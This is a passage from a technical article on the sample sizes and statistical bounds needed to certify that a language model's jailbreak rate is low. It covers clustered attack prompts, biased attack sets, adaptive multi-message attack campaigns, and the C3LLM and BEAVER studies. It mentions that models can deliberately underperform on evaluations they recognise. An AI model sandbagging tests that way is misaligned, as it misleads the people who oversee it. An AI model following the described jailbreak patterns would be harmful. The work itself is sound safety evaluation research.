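As before, the evaluator substitutes the threshold τ for p. For a threshold of 1%, no tolerated failures, m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the first term in the brackets is 0.0198 × 1.9 = 0.0376 and the second is 0.0667. The evaluator needs 313 clusters, or 3,130 prompts, compared with 793 if the prompts were independent.

About 2,000 of the 3,130 prompts come from the second term, which contains the range. This term has grown tenfold because one cluster can change the observed rate by m/n instead of 1/n. It does not depend on ρ, so the formula requires 2,600 prompts even if the correlation is zero. Multiplying 793 by the design effect of 1.9 alone would give only about 1,507.

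Most of this increase is avoidable, because Maurer's bound has no range term. It requires 2L(σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m + τ²)/t² clusters, which is 119 in this example, or 1,190 prompts. Hoeffding's inequality requires 14,979 clusters, or 149,790 prompts, however low ρ is.

All these formulas except Hoeffding's need a value for ρ.

### Counting each cluster once

If the run has no failures, the evaluator does not need ρ. Let Y be the share of a cluster's prompts that produce a harmful output. Y is 0 if the cluster has no failures and at most 1 otherwise, so its mean cannot exceed the chance that the cluster has at least one failure. A cluster with a mean failure rate of 1% therefore has at most a 99% chance of producing no failures, no matter how correlated its prompts' outcomes are.

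These chances multiply when the clusters are independent, so if the true rate is 1% or more, the chance of no failures in 299 clusters is at most 0.99^299, just under 5%. Zero failures across 299 independent clusters of equal size therefore certify a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This is the exact plan for independent prompts, with clusters in place of prompts.

The rule extends to runs with some failures. The evaluator counts a cluster as failed if any of its prompts produces a harmful output, and computes the Clopper-Pearson bound from the number of failed clusters. This is an upper confidence bound on the share of clusters that would fail, and p cannot be higher than that share. A run with one failed cluster in 473 still meets a threshold of 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that counting a group of attempts as a success when any one of them succeeds raises the measured rate, but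 here that only makes the bound more conservative.

Counting clusters can be much too cautious for a good model. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the outcomes are independent. The model would get through ten prompts from each of 299 clusters without a failure only 5% of the time. It would pass 74% of the time if tested on one prompt chosen at random from each cluster, and the certificate would be just as valid. New clusters, when available, are generally a better choice than more prompts from the old ones.

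The clusters need to be the same size because the rule weights them equally. Suppose 0.5% of templates always succeed and the rest never do, but each successful template accounts for 50 times as many prompts as each of the others. Their prompts make up 20% of the total, but a random draw of 299 templates would miss all of them 22% of the time. The evaluator can solve this by drawing clusters with probability proportional to their size and testing the same number of prompts from each. Otherwise the certificate covers an attack distribution in which every template is equally common.

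### What a model of the correlation can save

An evaluator with only 50 or 100 clusters might want to use the fact that prompts in a cluster do not always agree. The beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for this purpose, assumes that the clusters' jailbreak rates follow a Beta distribution with mean p and intra-cluster correlation ρ. With c = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the chance that a cluster of m prompts has no failures is the product of

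1 − pc/(c + i)

for i from 0 to m − 1. For p = 1%, m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, this chance is 93.2%, compared with 90.4% for ten independent prompts. The evaluator then needs 43 clusters without a failure, or 430 prompts. At ρ = 0.5 the chance rises to 97.1%, and the evaluator needs 103 clusters, or 1,030 prompts.

A rougher method multiplies the 299 prompts of the exact plan by the design effect, which gives 568 prompts at ρ = 0.1 and 1,645 at ρ = 0.5. These numbers are higher because the design effect describes the variance, which a cluster with many failures raises sharply. But in a test that allows no failures, five failures in a cluster have the same effect as one. Kaur therefore calls substituting an effective sample size into the binomial formula a heuristic, and advises against computing a Clopper-Pearson bound that way.

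The rough method has one advantage over the beta-binomial model, which is that it hardly depends on how the failures are spread. For a given mean and variance, the chance that a cluster has any failure is always at least the square of the mean number of failures divided by the mean of the squared number. With the design effect D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, this minimum is

mp/(D(1 − p) + mp).

An evaluator who is sure that ρ is at most 0.1 needs 58 clusters by this formula, or 580 prompts, whatever the pattern of failures. The rough method gives nearly the same number, 568.

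The pattern can greatly change the number of clusters needed. If 2% of templates succeed half the time and the rest never do, ρ is close to 0.5, but the evaluator needs 149 clusters instead of the 103 that the beta-binomial model gives for that ρ. With 103, a model with a true jailbreak rate of 1% would pass 12.5% of the time. The next table compares the methods for clusters of ten and a threshold of 1%, with no failures allowed.

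| ρ | Beta-binomial | 299 × design effect | Any pattern with this ρ | Bernstein with clusters | Counting each cluster once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 299 | 320 | 2,600 | 2,990 |
| 0.1 | 430 | 568 | 580 | 3,130 | 2,990 |
| 0.5 | 1,030 | 1,645 | 1,650 | 5,260 | 2,990 |
| 1 | 2,990 | 2,990 | 2,990 | 7,930 | 2,990 |

The savings depend on knowing ρ, which is hard to estimate from the test itself. If there are no failures, the outcomes do not vary within or between clusters, and the usual estimate of ρ is zero divided by zero. A few failures do not help much. In a run of 430 prompts at a true rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1, the evaluator would expect about four failures in three clusters, far too few to tell a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.5.

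Estimating ρ from a weaker model or a stronger attack is also risky. A model that refuses most templates completely but was never trained on one of them may have a much higher ρ than a model that fails occasionally on all of them. If an evaluator plans for ρ = 0.1 and tests 43 clusters, a model with a true rate of 1% passes 28% of the time when ρ is actually 0.5, and 65% of the time when it is 1. Counting each cluster once is therefore safer unless there is good evidence for an upper limit on ρ, and with one prompt per cluster this method takes only 299 prompts.

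### Prompts that belong to several clusters

Attack sets often combine every request with every template. Each prompt then belongs to two clusters, one for its request and one for its template, so the set does not divide into separate groups. *Large Deviations for Sums of Partly Dependent Random Variables* (Janson, 2002) proves bounds that cover this case.

Janson's method, which goes back to Hoeffding, divides the prompts into groups of independent prompts. For separate clusters of size m, the evaluator can form m such groups by putting one prompt from each cluster into each group. The usual exponential bound holds within each group. Because the exponential function is convex, the bound also holds for all the prompts together if its exponent is divided by the number of groups. In general, the divisor is the fractional chromatic number, which also allows a prompt to be shared between groups.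 Paulin (2012) briefly restates the results in *Concentration Inequalities in Locally Dependent Spaces*.

For clusters of ten and a threshold of 1%, Janson's version of Hoeffding's inequality requires 149,790 prompts, the same as applying Hoeffding's inequality to clusters directly. If all outcomes have the same distribution, Janson's version for rare events requires 6,000 prompts, or 600 clusters, which matches the 600 independent prompts that Maurer's formula requires. Janson remarks that the method is wasteful when the dependence is weak, because it uses no information about how strong the dependence is.

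Janson's bound is more informative when clusters overlap. Suppose an evaluator randomly draws 520 requests (the number in AdvBench) and 77 templates (the number included with the attack tool GPTFuzzer), then pairs every request with every template. This gives 40,040 prompts, but a group of independent prompts can contain at most 77, because each must have a different template. Covering all the prompts therefore takes 520 groups, and Janson's bound treats the whole set as 40,040/520 = 77 independent prompts.

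If none of the 40,040 prompts succeeds, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Any 77 of them that share no request and no template also have no successes, and their outcomes are independent, so the exact upper confidence bound is 3.8%. To certify a rate below 1%, the evaluator needs at least 299 templates and 299 requests, and could then use each just once.

### Why cluster-robust standard errors do not help

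The usual advice for clustered benchmarks is to correct the error bar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced the clustered standard error, which social scientists already used, to people who evaluate language models. The method starts from the ordinary estimate of the variance and adds, for every pair of prompts in the same cluster, the product of their deviations from the average score, divided by n². If scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, these products are mostly positive and the error bar grows.

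In Miller's examples, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each text, and 1.88 times for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. It was only 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, includes the method.

The correction does not help when a run has no failures. Every score then equals the average, so the error bar is 0 with or without the correction. The cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters from the data and measures how much the average changes, also gives an error bar of 0, because no new sample can contain a failure.

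Clustered standard errors can also be too small when there are some failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that neither ordinary nor clustered intervals contained the true value as often as they should. They recommend Bayesian models, including one in which the clusters' rates follow a Beta distribution. After a run with no failures, that model gives an interval of sensible width, but the width depends heavily on its prior on ρ.

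### Defining the clusters before the test

The number of clusters determines what an evaluator can certify, so the evaluator should decide it before seeing any outcomes. The following steps are enough for most attack sets.

1. **Decide what the certificate covers.** If it covers only attacks that use 77 named templates, the templates are fixed and sharing one doesn't make outcomes dependent. With a different random request for each prompt, the outcomes are then independent. If the certificate also covers new templates, every template forms a cluster.
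2. **Record where each prompt came from.** This includes the original request, the template, the technique, the language, and any instructions given to a model that wrote the prompt. Reconstructing these from the finished text is much harder.
3. **Put related prompts together.** *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has a useful working definition, in which a cluster is a prompt with its paraphrases and every response to any of them. In one of its tests, this reduced 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters.
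4. **Look for a coarser level.** Prompts may have different templates but a common source. *JudgeSense* (2026) first grouped its data by item, then noticed that its 250 relevance items came from only 50 topics, and repeated the analysis with the source records as clusters. Its conclusions survived, but a certificate might not. *SameFact* (2026) similarly sorted its material into 43 template families and checked its results with each family left out in turn.
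5. **Search for duplicates.** Text similarity can reveal links that the records miss. In doubtful cases the evaluator should merge the clusters, because merging can only lose prompts that would have counted, while a wrong split makes the bound too low.
6. **Choose the sample.** The evaluator draws the clusters at random, takes the same number of prompts from each (one is often best), and checks that there are enough clusters for the threshold.
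7. **Write down the rule for certification.** It should state how many failed clusters the plan tolerates, and the final report should give the number of clusters next to the number of prompts, as Miller suggests. If 290 clusters turn out clean, the evaluator must not divide one of them into ten afterwards to reach 299.

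## Attack sets that were selected, reused or adapted, and attackers who differ from them

An evaluator who counts clusters correctly still needs them to be a random sample of the attacks that the certificate covers, and the developer must not have used them to build the model. Public attack sets rarely meet either condition, because people assemble them from jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, and developers then train and tune against them. Real attackers also change their prompts in response to the model's answers.

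### Prompts kept because they worked before

Suppose a red team generates many candidate prompts, tries them on an older model and keeps those that succeed. Let s be the chance that the team keeps a candidate, and q the chance that the candidate succeeds against the new model. The new model's jailbreak rate on the kept prompts is then

p + (covariance of s and q)/(mean of s),

where p is its rate over all the candidates. The bias can therefore run either way. If the attacks that beat the old model also tend to beat the new one, the covariance is positive and the measured rate is too high. If the developer has trained the new model to resist those same attacks, the covariance can be negative and the measured rate too low.

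In the next table, a tenth of the candidates beat the old model, and the new model's true rate is 1% in both rows.

| | Rate on the kept prompts | Rate on the other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The old attacks still tend to work | 5% | 0.56% |
| The developer has fixed most of them | 0.1% | 1.1% |

For the model in the second row, there is a 74% chance that none of 299 kept prompts would produce harmful output, although the evaluator intended a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a rate below 1%.

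Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker builds using the target model, from transfer attacks, built using a different model. For a new model, a set of prompts that jailbroke earlier models contains only transfer attacks, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker with access to that model could do.

Selection also keeps some candidates that succeeded by luck. Suppose the candidates' success rates follow the Beta distribution from the section on repeated attempts, with α = 0.1, β = 99.9 and a mean of 0.1%. Candidates that succeed on their first attempt have an average success rate of only 1.1% when the team tries them again on the same model. Candidates that succeed on their first ten attempts average 9.2%.

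Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much such luck matters. They ran four automated attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and used two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as judges. In one comparison, they accepted a jailbreak prompt either after a single harmful verdict or only after ten in a row. They then retested the accepted prompts, counting a success only if all ten new verdicts were harmful. The stricter rule raised the success rate by 12 to 30 percentage points.

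They also tested a stricter scoring rule that required ten harmful verdicts instead of one. For prompts accepted after one verdict, this lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts to jailbreak another, fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. The size of the experiment is unclear because the paper mentions a set of 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

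Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts inflate attack success. That is true if success means a jailbreak that works every time, but an evaluator certifying a low rate should not use that definition. A prompt that works on half of its attempts would work ten times in a row only 0.1% of the time, so requiring ten straight successes would make the model look far safer than it is. This requirement is more useful for choosing prompts, because it makes the test harder.

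An evaluator can use selected prompts by defining the attack distribution to include the selection rule. The evaluator draws candidates independently from a stated source and applies one fixed rule to each, such as keeping it if it jailbreaks a named older model. The kept prompts are then independent draws from the source's prompts that jailbreak the older model, and the usual sample sizes apply to that narrower distribution. Keeping the best 100 of 10,000 candidates would not work, because whether one prompt is kept would depend on the others. To make a claim about the whole source, the evaluator needs to set aside a random sample of the candidates before filtering them.

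### Testing on prompts that the developer has used

The bounds assume that the model was fixed before the prompts were drawn. If a developer has trained a model to refuse the 520 AdvBench prompts, it will almost certainly refuse all of them when tested, however it handles new attacks. The evaluator can still accurately report the average over those 520 prompts, but the 0.57% bound no longer applies to the source they came from.

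Tuning has a similar effect even if nobody trains on the prompts. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a safety filter on the same 299 prompts and releases one that has no failures. If every version has a true jailbreak rate of 1%, each has a 5% chance of having no failures. If their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one version had no failures.

If K candidate defenses are fixed in advance, the developer can correct for choosing among them by testing each at error probability δ/K instead of δ. The developer may then release any candidate that passes, because the chance that at least one bad candidate passes is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is at most K × δ/K = δ. This holds even if all the candidates face the same prompts. With K = 20 and δ = 0.05, each candidate is tested at 0.0025, and the exact plan for a threshold of 1% requires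 597 prompts (ln(400)/0.01005 = 596.1, rounded up) instead of 299.

The number of prompts grows only with the logarithm of K, so a million candidates would need 1,673 prompts. This holds only if the developer fixes the list of candidates before seeing any results, which is difficult. A developer who reads the failures, patches them and tests again on the same prompts can end up with a filter that blocks those prompts and little else.

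The other remedy is to use the old set to choose the best of the 20 filters, then test only that one on 299 new prompts, with no correction. If it fails and the developer tries the runner-up, the developer has two chances to pass and needs the correction again. The new prompts must also come from new clusters if the certificate is to cover new templates, because a developer who has tuned against a template has in effect seen all of its prompts.

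Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep held-out prompts under controlled access. Such a body can safely reuse its prompts a limited number of times if it reveals only whether a model passed. Suppose a developer may submit up to 20 models in turn and stops at the first pass. Before the fifth submission, the developer can learn only that the first four failed. The developer could have decided in advance what to submit in that case, so the 20 submissions count as a fixed list and 597 prompts are enough.

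More detailed feedback greatly increases the number of prompts needed for reuse. If each rejection came with one of ten possible scores, the developer's next model could depend on the score, and the number of possible submissions would multiply by ten each round. Covering all of them over 20 rounds would take 4,662 prompts.

### Attackers who learn from earlier answers

A person attacking a model reads each answer before writing the next prompt. The outcomes are then dependent, because an early refusal changes which prompts come later. Freedman's inequality extends Bernstein's inequality to this situation.

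Let pᵢ be the chance that the i-th prompt succeeds, given all the earlier prompts and answers. The shortfall Dᵢ = pᵢ − Xᵢ then has mean 0 given that history, which makes the shortfalls a martingale difference sequence. Let W be the sum of their variances, each calculated given the history up to that point. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives Freedman's 1975 result for shortfalls no larger than b in size:

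P(sum of the Dᵢ ≥ ε and W ≤ v) ≤ exp(−ε²/(2(v + bε/3))).

With ε = nt, v = nσ² and b = 1, the right-hand side is Bernstein's bound. *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales* (2011) notes that when outcomes are independent, W is not random and the two inequalities are the same. The proof of Freedman's inequality multiplies conditional means one prompt at a time, whereas the proof of Bernstein's multiplies the means of independent factors. Hoeffding's inequality also has a martingale version, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, but it doesn't use the variance and so needs far more prompts when failures are rare.

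An evaluator cannot observe W, because it depends on the unknown chances pᵢ. For a run with no harmful outputs, the evaluator can use the gambler from the betting bounds instead. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and bets everything, at fair odds, that each answer will be harmless. A harmless answer multiplies the money by 1/(1 − pᵢ), and a harmful one loses it all. As before, the chance of turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. If the average of the pᵢ is at least 1%, 299 harmless answers in a row leave the gambler with at least 1/0.99^299 dollars, just over $20. So a clean run of 299 prompts is still enough to certify an average below 1% with 95% confidence, even if the attacker adapts every prompt.

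However, this result is about the average chance of success across the prompts the attacker tried, which can be very different from the attacker's chance of succeeding. Suppose an attacker sends 99 messages that build up a harmless-looking story and then makes a request that succeeds half the time. The average over the 100 messages is 0.5%. If three such attempts fail, which happens one time in eight, an evaluator has 300 harmless answers and can correctly certify an average below 1%, even though the attacker succeeds in half of all attempts.

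For this reason Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. Counting an expert's hundred messages separately would inflate n a hundredfold. To get a second independent trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different attacker or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

Campaigns take a lot of expert time. In December 2025 the UK government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the time the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The table assumes that each campaign takes four hours and fails.

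| Independent campaigns | 95% upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4 hours |
| 5 | 45% | 20 hours |
| 29 | 10% | 116 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 1,196 hours |

These certificates would cover only attackers of similar skill who spend no more than four hours. The institute's experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, so at present a model would probably fail such a test before cost became the main obstacle.

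Kaur's own calculation needs fewer campaigns because it measures how far a result should shift the odds that a model is unsafe. In the earlier example, one failed campaign divided those odds by 9. But if such campaigns succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would divide the odds by only 7.6. When an attack that beats nearly every model fails, the failure is therefore little evidence that the model is safe.

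### When real attacks differ from the test

Even if an evaluator has drawn the prompts properly and certified a jailbreak rate below 0.1%, real attackers may send the same kinds of prompts in different proportions. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which a model fails only on a group of prompts that is very rare in the test but makes up almost all prompts in deployment. The test rate is then close to 0 and the deployment rate close to 1, so a low test rate doesn't limit the deployment rate unless the evaluator assumes some link between the two.

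The simplest link is a limit on how much more common any attack can be in deployment. If no prompt is more than w times as likely there as in the test, each prompt contributes at most w times as much to the average, and

deployment rate ≤ w × test rate.

With w = 20, a certified rate of 0.1% implies a deployment rate of at most 2%. To certify a deployment rate below 1%, the evaluator would need to certify a test rate below 0.05%, which takes 5,990 prompts with no failures.

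This bound fails for attacks that never appear in the test, because no finite w covers them. If they make up at most a fraction e of attacks in deployment, the bound becomes (1 − e) × w × test rate + e. In the example, a 1% share of new attacks raises the bound from 2% to about 3%. The evaluator has to justify both w and e with information about real attacks, since the test provides none.

A small w is also a strong assumption, because attackers repeat what works. If one technique makes up 0.1% of the test prompts and always succeeds, while everything else fails, the test rate is 0.1%. Once attackers learn that technique and use only it, w is 1,000 and the deployment rate is 100%.

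Testing each technique separately protects against this. Suppose the evaluator draws 299 prompts for each of 20 techniques and certifies the model only if none of the 5,980 prompts succeeds. If any technique has a success rate of 1% or more, the chance that all 299 of its prompts fail is at most 5%, so the evaluator does not need to divide δ by 20. The certificate covers attackers who mix the 20 techniques in any proportions, as long as their harmful requests resemble those in the test. This takes almost the same number of prompts as pooling the techniques and assuming w = 20, but the evaluator does not have to guess how often attackers use each one.

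Some evidence suggests that the prompts in public benchmarks are quite unlike everyday queries. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, using one measure based on shared words and one on embeddings.

| Average similarity | Shared words | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Between benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

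By either measure, benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. But an evaluator can learn little about w from this, because the user queries are ordinary and a good attack set should differ from ordinary use. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could still be close to real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question. Kaur argues that building one is more urgent than making the benchmarks bigger. Average similarity also can't rule out a rare kind of prompt on which the model always fails.

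A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Choosing the right prompts does not prevent this if something else in the conversation, such as an artificial system prompt, reveals the test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. A model that suspects a jailbreak test may still act as it normally would, but if it becomes more careful, even a perfectly random sample of prompts underestimates the jailbreak rate.

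### Drawing prompts from a specified generator

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by writing a program that generates attacks at random and certifying the model against that program alone. The prompts are then independent by construction, any selection is part of the program, and new prompts are easy to generate. The program can also include an adaptive attacker if each complete conversation counts as one outcome. Two research projects have tested language models this way.

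In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) introduced C3LLM, which certifies models against random conversations. They took 68 harmful requests from HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, language models wrote 100 related but milder questions, and the researchers linked questions whose meanings were similar but not nearly identical. A conversation has five questions and counts as a failure if GPT-4o judges that any answer reveals the harmful information.

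The questions were chosen in four ways. The first draws them at random and puts a jailbreak in front of each with 20% probability. The second follows links between related questions, and the third does the same but ends on a question close to the harmful request. The fourth is adaptive, favoring questions closer to the harmful request after an answer and further from it after a refusal.

For each request and each method, the researchers ran 50 conversations and calculated a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. The table shows the median lower and upper limits for the cybercrime requests.

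| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Linked questions ending near the request | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

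The adaptive column shows Kaur's proposal carried out by an automated attacker. The questions within a conversation depend on earlier answers, but the 50 conversations are independent of one another. For Claude Sonnet 4, the adaptive attacker's median lower limit is almost as high as the median upper limit for random questions with jailbreaks, so an upper bound for one of these generators would be a poor guide to the other. Longer conversations generally raised the limits for several models, so a certificate for five-question conversations would not cover ten-question ones.

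Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to show that the risk is high. Fifty conversations are enough for that, but too few to certify a low rate. With no failures in 50 conversations, the upper limit is 7.1%, or 5.8% with a one-sided bound. Certifying a rate below 1% for a single request and method would take 299 conversations without a failure.

Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, combine random prompts with an exact analysis of each one. BEAVER uses the model's word probabilities to explore the most likely beginnings of a response first, rather than sampling responses. It adds up the probability of responses that satisfy a fixed rule and of those that violate it, and the unexplored remainder is the gap between its lower and upper bounds. BEAVER labels a prompt risky if it proves that the model violates the rule more than 10% of the time, and safe if it proves that the model satisfies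 the rule at least 90% of the time. The remaining prompts are left undecided.

Each prompt combines a base request with a random context. The program starts with a short role-play text. After each sentence, it inserts any of 20 to 32 extra instructions, such as an order not to refuse, each with a probability of 5%. This produced 10,000 prompts that try to make a model reveal email addresses, 4,096 that ask for code likely to be insecure and 5,000 that invite toxic text. The researchers drew 300 at random for each task. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of prompts that BEAVER proves risky.

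| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8% | 29.0–40.0% | 13.8–22.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1% | 27.1–37.9% | 25.8–36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7% | 34.4–45.8% | 83.0–90.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1% | 33.4–44.8% | 90.3–96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1% | 45.9–57.4% | 89.5–95.6% |

Each task has only 32 or 50 base requests, so many of the 300 prompts share one. The draws are still independent, because the certificate covers only prompts built from those requests.

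These intervals give only a lower bound on the share of risky prompts, because they count undecided prompts as not risky. For Qwen3-4B and insecure code, BEAVER proved 103 prompts risky and 54 safe, and left 143 undecided. To get an upper bound, an evaluator has to count the undecided prompts as risky too, which gives 246 risky prompts out of 300 and a bound of about 86%. Even a prompt that BEAVER proves safe may produce a violation up to 10% of the time, which is far too often to certify a rate of 1 in 1,000.

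Suresh and colleagues could in principle get a ceiling on the average violation rate by treating BEAVER's upper limit for each prompt as a graded outcome. That ceiling would currently be high. In the toxicity test, it could not be much below 32%, because BEAVER could confirm on average only 68% of Qwen3-4B's responses as acceptable. BEAVER also needs the model's word probabilities and a rule that a program can check, and the tests capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words).

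If the evaluator draws prompts from a specified generator, the statistics are fully defensible, but the certificate applies only to that generator's mix of prompts. Suppose 99.5% of the prompts use obsolete jailbreaks. A model that resists all of those but fails on every other prompt has a true jailbreak rate of 0.5%, and can validly be certified as below 1%. The evaluator should fix the generator and the probability of each technique before the test, publish both, and preferably certify each technique separately.
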